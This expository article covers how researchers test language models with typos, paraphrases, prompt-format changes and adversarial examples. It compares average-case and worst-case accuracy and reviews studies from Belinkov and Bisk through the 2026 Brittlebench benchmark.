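# Testing language models with altered and adversarial inputs

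## What it means to test a language model by changing its input

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, such as an answer to a question, a translation, or a label like "positive" or "negative". Researchers mostly measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed lists of items, each with a gold answer (the answer the test counts as correct). A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered items it gets right.

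Clean accuracy measures how well a model does on a benchmark's exact sentences. Users type other sentences, with spelling mistakes and unexpected wording, and a model that answers the benchmark version of a question correctly can fail on a version that any reader would call the same. So researchers deliberately change benchmark items and run the model again. Each such change is called a perturbation. Large recent models still have this problem. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as freely downloadable models did when researchers altered words in the prompt or added context to it.

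### One item, four changes

Here is an invented item. The passage reads "Marta opened the bakery in 1998. Luis sold it in 2011." The question is "Who opened the bakery?" and the gold answer is "Marta". A tester might change it in any of these ways:

| Change | New version | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "Who opnened the bakery?" | Marta |
| Synonym | "Who started the bakery?" | Marta |
| Distractor | The passage gains the sentence "Ana opened the pharmacy in 1999." | Marta |
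| One-word change of meaning | "Who sold the bakery?" | Luis |

A distractor is an added sentence that doesn't change the right answer. The typo, the synonym and the distractor must all satisfy label preservation, the requirement that the altered input keep the gold answer of the original. Changing "opened" to "sold" deliberately violates this requirement. Testers need both kinds of change because a program that always printed the first name in the passage would pass the typo, synonym and distractor tests and fail only the question about the sale.

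Each test comes with a claim about how the answers before and after the change should relate: they should match, or they should differ in a known way. Software engineers call such a claim a metamorphic relation, and since 1998 they have used the idea on programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs is

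$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_1$ the original input and $x_2$ the altered one. $R_i$ relates the inputs ("$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$") and $R_o$ relates the outputs ("the two answers are the same"). The model fails when $R_i$ holds but $R_o$ doesn't. In one case, GPT-4 judged that one sentence had no clear logical relation to another, but after a paraphrase it judged that the first sentence followed from the second. A tester can tell that at least one of those answers is wrong without knowing which. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer twice will pass.

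Some tests allow the answer to change within limits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested commercial programs that rate the mood of a text. They first swapped place names in tweets to airlines, which should not change the rating, and Google's program failed 20.8% of those tests. They also added phrases such as "You are lame." and counted a failure only if the rating became noticeably more positive. Google's program failed 34.6% of those tests.

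These tests work only if the relation holds for the pair of inputs being compared. Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests on three models and found violations in 18% of cases on average. They then read 937 of the violations and judged only about 60% to be real errors. If that share held throughout, the true failure rate would be nearer 11%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) presents a framework meant to catch bad variants earlier. Each meaning-preserving variant must keep the original numbers and gold answer, and a language model judge must agree that the meaning is unchanged. These checks help, but they make the test depend on the judge.

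Whether a change to the input preserves the correct label also depends on the task. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a program that classifies passages as modern or early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### The tasks

Machine translation has no single label to preserve, so Michel's thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), proposes judging a perturbation by whether it keeps the meaning of the source sentence and destroys the meaning of the translation. The usual automatic score for translations is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words the output shares with a human translation. A good translation in different words can therefore score badly. Michel found that chrF, which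 compares sequences of characters, tracked human judgements of meaning better than BLEU did.

In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Given the premise "A little girl kneeling in the dirt crying", the hypothesis "A little girl is very sad" is an entailment because it follows from the premise. "The girl is asleep in bed" would be a contradiction, and "The girl has lost her dog" would be neutral. The gold label is decided by human vote, and people can disagree. For one pair in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), three of five annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

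In a reading comprehension task, the model gets a passage and a question and must find the answer in the passage. A common score, F1, gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, shows a real item whose correct answer is the quarterback John Elway. After someone adds a sentence about a "Quarterback Jeff Dean" in a "Champ Bowl" to the passage, the model answers "Jeff Dean".

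Speech recognition turns a recording into text. Its usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A perturbation adds sound to the recording or alters the sound already in it.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Once an item has many variants, there are two quite different ways to score a model on them. Take a benchmark of $N$ items, where item $i$ has input $x_i$ and gold answer $y_i$. Let $T(x_i)$ be the set of variants that the tester permits, and $D_i$ a probability distribution over that set (say, "swap two adjacent letters at a random place"). Average-case accuracy is the accuracy on variants drawn at random:

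$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr_{x' \sim D_i}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

Worst-case accuracy gives credit for an item only if the model gets every permitted variant right:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i \text{ for all } x' \in T(x_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

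Suppose each item has 20 equally likely variants, and the model fails on each with probability 1%, independently of the others. Average-case accuracy is 99%. The model gets all 20 variants of an item right with probability $0.99^{20}$, so worst-case accuracy is about 82%. With 100 variants per item, worst-case accuracy would be about 37%, and the average would still be 99%.

This result depends partly on the independence assumption. If 1% of items fail on all 20 variants and the rest never fail, average and worst-case accuracy are both 99%. If no item fails on more than one variant, the same number of failures affects 20% of the items, and worst-case accuracy is 80%. An average of 99% in this example is therefore compatible with worst-case accuracy anywhere from 80% to 99%, so a tester who wants the worst-case figure has to measure it.

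Whether average or worst-case accuracy matters more depends on who supplies the inputs. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) favours the average for ordinary use, and argues that random sampling can estimate it and that it describes typical failure rates. Worst-case accuracy suits a setting where somebody is deliberately looking for failures. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) takes a middle position, asking for correct answers on most perturbations instead of all.

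The average also has a weakness, because it applies to only one particular $D_i$. Two laboratories can both report accuracy "under typos" but test different typos. *perturber* (2026), a software library of 68 ready-made perturbations, exists partly because researchers keep writing their own versions, and small differences between these versions mean the results are not directly comparable. The result also depends on the random draw. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports a drop of only 1.3 percentage points under typos for one of its 41 models, but warns that this comes from a single random draw.

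Worst-case accuracy is harder to measure because the set of variants is usually enormous. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let each word of a film review change to one of a few similar words, which gave the median review $10^{31}$ variants, too many to test. Testers instead use a search algorithm that tries some variants and stops when it finds a failure or reaches a preset limit.

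An incomplete search can miss inputs that make the model fail. Any error this causes overstates worst-case accuracy, provided that the failures the search does count are valid. In the 20-variant example, a tester who tried only 5 variants per item would find that the model answered all of them correctly for about 95% of items ($0.99^5$), when the true figure for all 20 variants is 82%.

*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the testing library TextAttack, reports a small test on 200 film reviews. The classifier got 157 of them right, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The search then found a variant that the classifier got wrong for 128 of those 157. That left 29 correct out of 200, so accuracy under attack was 14.5%, and true worst-case accuracy was the same or lower. The attack success rate was 128 out of 157, or 81.5%. Papers report both accuracy under attack, which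 is a share of all the reviews, and attack success rate, which is a share of those the classifier first got right.

For some models, researchers can also prove a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Jia and colleagues did this by tracking the range of values each number inside the network can take across all variants at once. They trained one network on extra, randomly altered reviews. The search showed that its worst-case accuracy was at most 35.2%, but the proof guaranteed only 0.3%, so the true figure could be almost anywhere between them. For a network they trained to do well under this proof method, the upper bound was 75.0% and the lower bound was 74.2%.

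### What the attacker can see and wants to achieve

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change would push it hardest towards an error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, which may include probabilities or just a final answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes a method called AddAny that builds a distractor word by word. AddAny queries the model many times and needs the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, so it can't be used on a service that returns only a final answer. The paper's AddSent method needs far less access.

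Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model produces any wrong output. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces the specific wrong output the attacker chose. For example, Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that a speech recogniser transcribed them as phrases the researchers had picked. A model can resist targeted attacks but not untargeted ones, so the success rates of the two kinds aren't comparable.

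### From images to text

The term "adversarial example", for an input that someone builds or chooses because it makes a particular model fail, comes from image classification. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

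The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in their legal range. This was a white-box, targeted attack, and it worked on every network tested. In one set of photographs, the altered copies looked unchanged to a person, but the network labelled them all "ostrich".

Their test on handwritten digits shows that worst-case changes can harm accuracy far more than random ones. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on pixel values from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51% of them right. Some adversarial images also fooled other networks trained from scratch on separate data.

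This method is harder to apply to text. An attacker can change a pixel by any amount, however small, but can only change text by replacing whole characters or words, and readers can see every replacement. Morris and colleagues point out that two different strings of text are never truly indistinguishable, and that changing one word may be enough to change the meaning, as when "a summer's day" becomes "a winter's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet. Researchers have therefore settled for altered text that is similar to the original. TextAttack sorts attacks into those that keep the text looking much the same, such as typos, and those meant to keep its meaning, such as synonym swaps.

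A series of small changes in meaning can also produce a large one. Jia and colleagues calculated that if they treated each word as equivalent to its near neighbours, those neighbours as equivalent to theirs, and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words would fall into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore measured every swap from the original sentence and let each word change at most once.

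### Where the altered inputs come from

Two of the four main ways researchers make these tests are random sampling and algorithmic search. In random sampling, they draw changes from a rule or from a stock of real mistakes to estimate average-case accuracy. Belinkov and Bisk did this when they fed misspelt sentences to translation systems. In algorithmic search, researchers look for a variant of each item that makes the model fail, which gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

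Expert design relies on people who know which ability they want to test. *Breaking NLI* uses inference items whose answers depend on a single word. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits that usually change the correct answer. The experts did this without looking at a model's outputs, so that one model's behaviour would not bias the edits. The paper calls this almost the methodological opposite of an adversarial example, in which the model's answer changes but the correct answer does not. Its strictest score credits a model only when it gets every item in a group of edits right.

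In adversarial data collection, people write new examples, check a particular model's answers, and keep the examples it gets wrong. That model's accuracy on the kept examples is therefore zero, whatever its accuracy on other examples.

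## Random spelling noise in machine translation and in current language models

The simplest way to alter inputs at random is to misspell words. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, misspelt words in transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, and measured how well three systems still translated them into English. All three systems work with units smaller than a word, so one might expect them to cope with a wrong letter. The char2char system reads and writes single characters, while charCNN computes a representation of each word from short runs of its letters. Nematus splits text into sub-word units, which are fragments that a program selects by frequency. Common words mostly stay whole, while rare words, including misspelt ones, are broken into pieces.

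Belinkov and Bisk used rules to generate four kinds of synthetic noise. The rules swap two neighbouring letters inside a word, scramble everything between the first and last letters (so "noise" can become "nisoe"), scramble the whole word, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. For natural noise, they collected misspellings that people had made, using corrections from Wikipedia's edit history and from language learners' writing. They replaced every word in the test that had a recorded misspelling with that misspelling, picking one at random if there were several.

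These are the BLEU scores from German to English:

| Input | "noise" becomes | charCNN | char2char | Nematus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | noise | 34.79 | 29.97 | 34.22 |
| Swap | nosie | 9.25 | 5.68 | 3.39 |
| Keyboard typo | noide | 6.40 | 2.96 | 0.61 |
| Full scramble | iones | 1.02 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Natural errors | (from the list) | 14.02 | 12.68 | 10.68 |

Scrambling the middle of each word did little more harm than swapping two of its letters. In French, charCNN's score fell from 42.54 to 10.52 with swaps and to 9.71 with scrambled middles. The difference is probably small because one swap already destroys most of the letter patterns the system has learned.

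### How many words changed

These scores come from tests with very high noise levels. The tests swapped letters in every word of four or more letters and added keyboard typos to every word. Natural errors replaced about 40% of the words in the German test. The German error list covered only 1,344 words, but many of them were common. It covered 25% of words longer than four letters.

The natural noise therefore consisted of the kinds of errors people make, but not at the rate they make them. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in a collection of Reddit posts contain a misspelling. Annotators had corrected 8.9% of the words in a set of German tweets they used.

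Belinkov and Bisk plotted translation quality against the share of German words changed, and concluded that even small amounts of noise cause substantial drops. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports figures for a similar curve, using a newer type of model on the same collection of talks, with natural errors from similar sources. BLEU was 34.20 on clean German, 32.73 with errors in 2.44% of words, 27.93 with errors in 9.72%, and 12.49 with errors in 39.36%. The loss is nearly linear, at about 0.6 points for each additional 1% of words misspelt. This model would lose a little over one point at the Reddit error rate, and between five and six at the rate in the tweets.

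At low doses most of the sentences contain no error at all. If each word has probability $p$ of containing an error, independently of the others, then a sentence of $n$ words contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 20-word sentence, this is about 36% when $p$ is 2.18% and over 99.9% when $p$ is 40%. The headline scores therefore come from text in which almost every sentence has errors, usually several.

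### How easily people read scrambled text

Belinkov and Bisk considered the drops especially severe because people read such text without difficulty. They begin with the claim, from an internet meme ("Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy"), that letter order doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place, and cite several psychology papers in support. They also gave a German version of the meme to one native speaker who hadn't seen it before, and who translated it correctly. Nematus left most of it in scrambled German, and char2char repeated a phrase about the "most important features" of Cambridge.

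One reader and one passage is thin evidence, and the passage is unusually easy. *The 'Cambridge email'*, a web page by reading researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, gives several reasons. Words of two or three letters can't change under the meme's rule, so the grammar stays intact. Most of the displaced letters have only swapped places with a neighbour, and the next word is often easy to guess. The researchers' alternative opening, "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", follows the same rule but is much harder to read.

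A paper that Belinkov and Bisk cite offers better evidence of how much jumbled letters hinder reading. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read sentences with transposed letters in about 40% of the words. Reading speed fell from 255 words a minute to 227 when the transpositions were inside the word, to 189 when they were at the end, and to 163 when they were at the beginning. The students answered comprehension questions accurately, though half said they hadn't understood a few words.

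Belinkov and Bisk mention only the smallest of these slowdowns, 11%. That figure is the relevant one for their inner-letter swaps, although they swapped letters in more of the words than Rayner and colleagues did. It doesn't apply to the full scramble, which also moves first and last letters, or to keyboard typos, which put a wrong letter in the word. Rayner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which wrong letters at least doubled reading time. People cope far better with swaps than Nematus did, but "no trouble" overstates it. *Word Form Matters* (2025) still makes the stronger claim, citing the eye-movement study for the view that recognition "remains stable" if the outer letters are intact, although the study's main finding was that jumbled letters always slow reading.

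### Spell-checking, order-blind words and noisy training

Belinkov and Bisk tried correcting misspelled text with Google's spell-checker before running it through Google Translate, accepting the checker's first suggestion each time. On French with natural errors, the score rose from 16.7 to 21.4, compared with 43.3 on clean text. German improved from 18.6 to 25.0, but Czech got slightly worse, falling from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often suggested a long list of inflected forms for a Czech word, and choosing among them would require a good model of the grammar.

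They also built a system, meanChar, that ignores letter order. It assigns each letter $c$ a list of numbers $e(c)$ and represents a word $w$ with letters $c_1, \dots, c_k$ by the average:

$$r(w) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e(c_j)$$

The meanChar model represents each word by the average of its character embeddings. "Noise", "nosie" and "iones" have the same average, so scrambling the letters within a word cannot affect the translation. In French, meanChar scored 34.26 BLEU on both clean and scrambled text, whereas charCNN scored 42.54 on clean text and 1.71 on fully scrambled text. But keyboard typos change the average, and they lowered meanChar's score to 4.27. In Czech, meanChar scored only 3.73 even on clean text, which Belinkov and Bisk tentatively attribute to the language's complex word forms.

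Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, proposes that a system which cannot distinguish "form" from "from" can still work because relatively few English words become identical when their inner letters are scrambled, and those that do tend to occur in very different contexts.

The most successful remedy was to train charCNN on misspelt text. After training on fully scrambled French, it scored 39.73 on scrambled text but only 3.11 on keyboard typos. After training on a mixture of full scrambles, keyboard typos and natural errors, it scored at least 31.77 on every kind of noise and 36.97 on clean text, 5.6 points below the system trained on clean text alone. Belinkov and Bisk found that the network trained on scrambles gave nearly equal weight to each letter position, which is roughly what meanChar does by design.

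The scores on natural errors after this training are probably inflated, because the training and test errors came from the same list and many of the misspellings in the test had already appeared in training.

### Whether synthetic training noise helps with real errors

Lists of real errors exist for few languages, while a program can generate synthetic errors in any quantity. But Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic errors didn't protect a system against real ones. Their best German system trained only on synthetic errors scored 15.59 on real errors, hardly better than the 14.02 of the system trained on clean text.

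Karpukhin and colleagues found the opposite. During training they left 60% of words unchanged and, with equal probability, deleted, inserted or replaced a letter or swapped two letters in each of the others. With natural errors in 39.36% of the German words, this training raised BLEU from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. The score on clean text fell by only 0.67. Under the heaviest natural noise, French gained 7.95 points and Czech gained 2.27.

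Karpukhin and colleagues used a different architecture from Belinkov and Bisk. They also kept most training words clean and generated new errors on each pass through the data, whereas Belinkov and Bisk used one fixed noisy copy. But the choice of errors seems to account for much of the disagreement. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed deletions from the training errors, the German score dropped from 23.34 to 14.96. Removing insertions reduced it to 18.81, and removing swaps made almost no difference. Training on swaps alone raised the score by 1.55 points, while training on replacements alone lowered it by 0.50.

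Belinkov and Bisk trained only on reordered and replaced letters, so their gain of about 1.6 points is roughly what one would expect from these later results. Their analysis of some 40 German errors also suggests that this training left out common kinds of error. About a third were omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren", and another third followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", which also drops a letter.

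I therefore wouldn't treat the two papers as flatly contradictory. Synthetic noise can help with natural misspellings if it includes deletions and insertions, though in 2024 Peters and Martins still called the matter an open question. The benefit also depends on how many errors there are. Karpukhin and colleagues' German model gained 3.39 points when 9.72% of words had errors, but only 0.22 points when 2.44% did. On Reddit posts, training with synthetic noise made no clear difference, raising the score by half a point in one translation direction and lowering it by half a point in the other. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that misspellings are a small part of what makes such posts hard to translate. Other difficulties include deliberate abbreviations, such as the French "catho" for "catholique".

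### Translation models since 2017

While researchers were working on these remedies, newer translation models became much less sensitive to misspellings. Peters and Martins compared a small model trained on a single language pair (OPUS), a large multilingual one (NLLB), and two language models, Tower and GPT-3.5. They altered between 10% and 100% of the words and scored the output with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the source and a human reference. To each set of scores they fitted a line

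$$\text{COMET}(p) - \text{COMET}(0) \approx \beta p$$

where $p$ is the share of altered words. The slope $\beta$ is the number of points gained or lost when every word changes. For swaps, from German to English, they found:

| System | Parameters | COMET on clean text | Slope $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 74 million | 88.24 | −65.80 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 89.31 | −18.20 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 89.62 | −28.54 |
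| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 89.64 | −4.36 |

The four systems score within 1.4 points of each other on clean text, so a clean benchmark would barely show the difference. GPT-3.5 was not equally steady across all tests, though, and its slope for swaps in Korean-to-English translation was −20.89.

Nobody fully knows why the newer models do better. None of the open ones used training methods designed for robustness. Size and the number of languages don't explain it by themselves. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while a similarly sized version of NLLB did almost as well as the large one. GPT-3.5 also splits misspelt words into more fragments, with keyboard typos raising its average from 1.24 fragments per English word to 2.23, compared with a rise from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS.

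Peters and Martins also tested natural errors at their natural frequency. They translated tweets in their original form and in a version corrected by hand, then compared the translations using an automatic estimate of quality. From English to German, OPUS scored 6.54 points lower on the uncorrected tweets, while GPT-3.5 scored only 1.15 points lower. A strong automatic corrector improved OPUS's translations of text with heavy synthetic noise by over 40 COMET points, but on Reddit posts both correctors they tried made every system worse by at least a point.

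### Language models that answer questions

GPT-4 could handle text far more damaged than typing errors would leave it. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters of every word in recent news sentences, which the model was unlikely to have memorised, and asked it to restore the originals. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reduced the edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) by 96%, and GPT-3.5 reduced it by 73%.

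They then asked multiple-choice questions about scrambled passages. Since a model can sometimes guess the answer without the passage, they took as a floor its accuracy when random letters replaced the passage's words:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{scrambled}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

GPT-4 scored 87.8% on this measure, so it kept most of the benefit of having the passage. Fully scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 66.9% to 64.2%, and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%. Cao and colleagues could not explain why GPT-4 does so well, because OpenAI has published little about its training. They did find that fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama-2-13b, on scrambled text improved its performance.

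Typos can still lower the accuracy of language models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the later GPT-4o on 100 school mathematics problems, with instructions to reason step by step. Mild letter swaps reduced its accuracy from 90% to 70%. A model that can restore a misspelled sentence on request evidently may still misread it in the middle of another task. *Brittlebench* likewise found that typos and spacing changes lowered the scores of even the largest models it tested by several points.

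*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini scored 82.10% on a broad multiple-choice exam, 74.85% with typos in 5% of the words, and 68.78% with typos in 75% of them. Going from no typos to 5% lowered the score by 7.25 points, more than the 6.07 points lost between 5% and 75%. This pattern is very different from the nearly straight-line decline in translation, and I can't tell whether the steep initial drop reflects the model or some other difference between the clean and altered prompts.

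*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest recent test, covering 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in 12 languages. It introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. The program mostly alters longer words, never changes the first letter, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. With typos in 10% of words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score, averaged over tasks and languages, and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

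The effect of the noise varied greatly by language. At the same 10% rate, the Gemma models' average score rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian. The Qwen models fell from 38.3 to 31.6 in Bengali. Testing only in English would have missed most of the problem. The effect also varied by task. Natural language inference scores held up well under light noise, while mathematics scores fell sharply as the noise increased.

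### What a random-noise score estimates

Scores under random misspellings measure average-case performance, so each holds only for the kinds and frequencies of errors used. The particular random sample may make little difference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) generated its Korean typos with three random seeds, and a model's accuracy on any one kind of typo varied by at most 0.57 points.

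The type of spelling error can greatly affect a model's score, even when the error rate stays the same. Zhao and colleagues tested one Gemma model on the same mathematics problems with errors from three sources, each affecting 70% of the words. The model scored 38.8% with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with edits taken from Wikipedia's history, and 12.0% with letter changes that ignored keyboard layout. MulTypo is designed to leave numbers unchanged, which may explain part of its advantage in mathematics, but its errors also lowered scores the least on the other four tasks at that rate.

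Realism also doesn't determine which figure to use. Readers of English judged MulTypo's errors natural about twice as often as errors generated without regard to the keyboard. But the Wikipedia edits, which real people made, were the most harmful of the three in every task except mathematics, perhaps because some of them replace a word with a different word. To predict how a model will perform for a particular group of users, a tester needs a sample of the errors those users make, at the rate they make them.

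## Rerunning whole benchmarks with small changes to the prompt

Two prompts can differ in many ways besides spelling and still ask the same thing. One might use "Question:" where the other uses "QUESTION -", or "choose" where the other uses "select". To find out how much these details matter, researchers make many versions of an existing benchmark without changing the gold answers, then run each model on every version. They compare the scores and check whether the models still rank in the same order.

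### Formats and instructions

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout. They wrote a small grammar of prompt formats, in which a tester can vary the capitals in a label such as "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing between fields and the numbering of answer options. For each of 53 tasks they sampled ten equivalent formats $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$ and computed the spread,

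$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

where $m(p_i)$ is the model's accuracy with format $p_i$. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Testing more formats could only have widened these spreads.

A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same format doesn't make a comparison fair. When one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, led the other by at least two points, a different format put the other ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

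In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instruction instead. GPT-3.5 wrote more than 200 paraphrases per task, and an annotator removed the faulty ones. They compared the model rankings from different paraphrases using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the rankings are the same and approaches 0 as they disagree. $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks.

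Very small edits sometimes had large and opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to summarize performance depends on the purpose. A company that will tune its prompt for one product should compare models on their best instruction, while a model developer may care more about the average across instructions. On the simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each used its best instruction, but had lower average performance.

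### How much of the variation comes from scoring

A program usually marks these tests, and it can mark a correct answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompt changes. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On multiple-choice questions, a common scoring method ignores what the model would write and counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Sclar and colleagues mainly used this kind of method. Hua and colleagues compared it with a judge, a second language model that reads the written answer and decides whether it matches the benchmark's correct answer.

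On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under the older method, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with that method and half a point with the judge. For the same four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with the older method to 0.92 with the judge.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge removed only some of the instability, and the correlation for those four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's headline figure for GPQA, 0.90, includes three commercial models that the older method couldn't score.

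Human annotators also graded answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA the share was 48%. Hua and colleagues regard this variation as minimal, which seems to understate it. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

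### Fifteen perturbations on newer models

*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta and two universities released in March 2026 and revised in October, applies the same design to newer models and a wider range of changes:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos; deleted common words; merged words; split words; spaces around punctuation; random runs of spaces |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text |
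| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new grammar, or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o |

Some of the changes to the prompts are large. One gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, whereas people misspell roughly 2% of words on Reddit.

*Brittlebench* used six multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC and GPQA for science, MMLU for many academic subjects, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, MathQA for mathematics and LogiQA for logic. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families.

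To check that the questions still had the same answers, they used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 original questions with versions altered by the four word-level changes most likely to do damage. GPT-5 judged that only five altered questions (0.2%) had lost information needed for the answer. Such changes can alter a question's logic, for example by breaking up "greater than". Three expert annotators labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time.

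That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If both figures refer to the same yes-or-no question, the annotators must have rejected nearly all of the 6% of pairs on which they disagreed with the judge, because the judge passed 99.8% of all pairs. They therefore thought that around one altered question in 20 was damaged, and some of the measured drops in accuracy are not much larger than that.

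### How far the scores fell

These are the clean scores and the drops, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, for five of the eight models:

| Model | Clean | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
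| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each figure in the table is the drop under the most damaging perturbation in the group. For Opus 4.5, runs of spaces lowered the score by 6.49 points, deleted words by 4.56, typos by 4.28, merged and split words by about 1.9 each, and spaces around punctuation by 0.19. The average over these six changes is 3.2 points, about half the figure in the table. For GPT-5, typos caused the largest drop, and the average is 5.5 points. The word-level group has more chances to produce a large drop because it contains six perturbations and the other groups contain three each.

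Worst-case accuracy falls even further than these figures show, because each figure comes from applying one perturbation to the whole benchmark rather than finding the worst variant of each item.

The table doesn't establish whether GPT-5 is more sensitive than Opus 4.5. *Brittlebench* resampled the six benchmarks and reports 95% intervals of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus 4.5's word-level drop and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5's. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and more reasoning might change its results.

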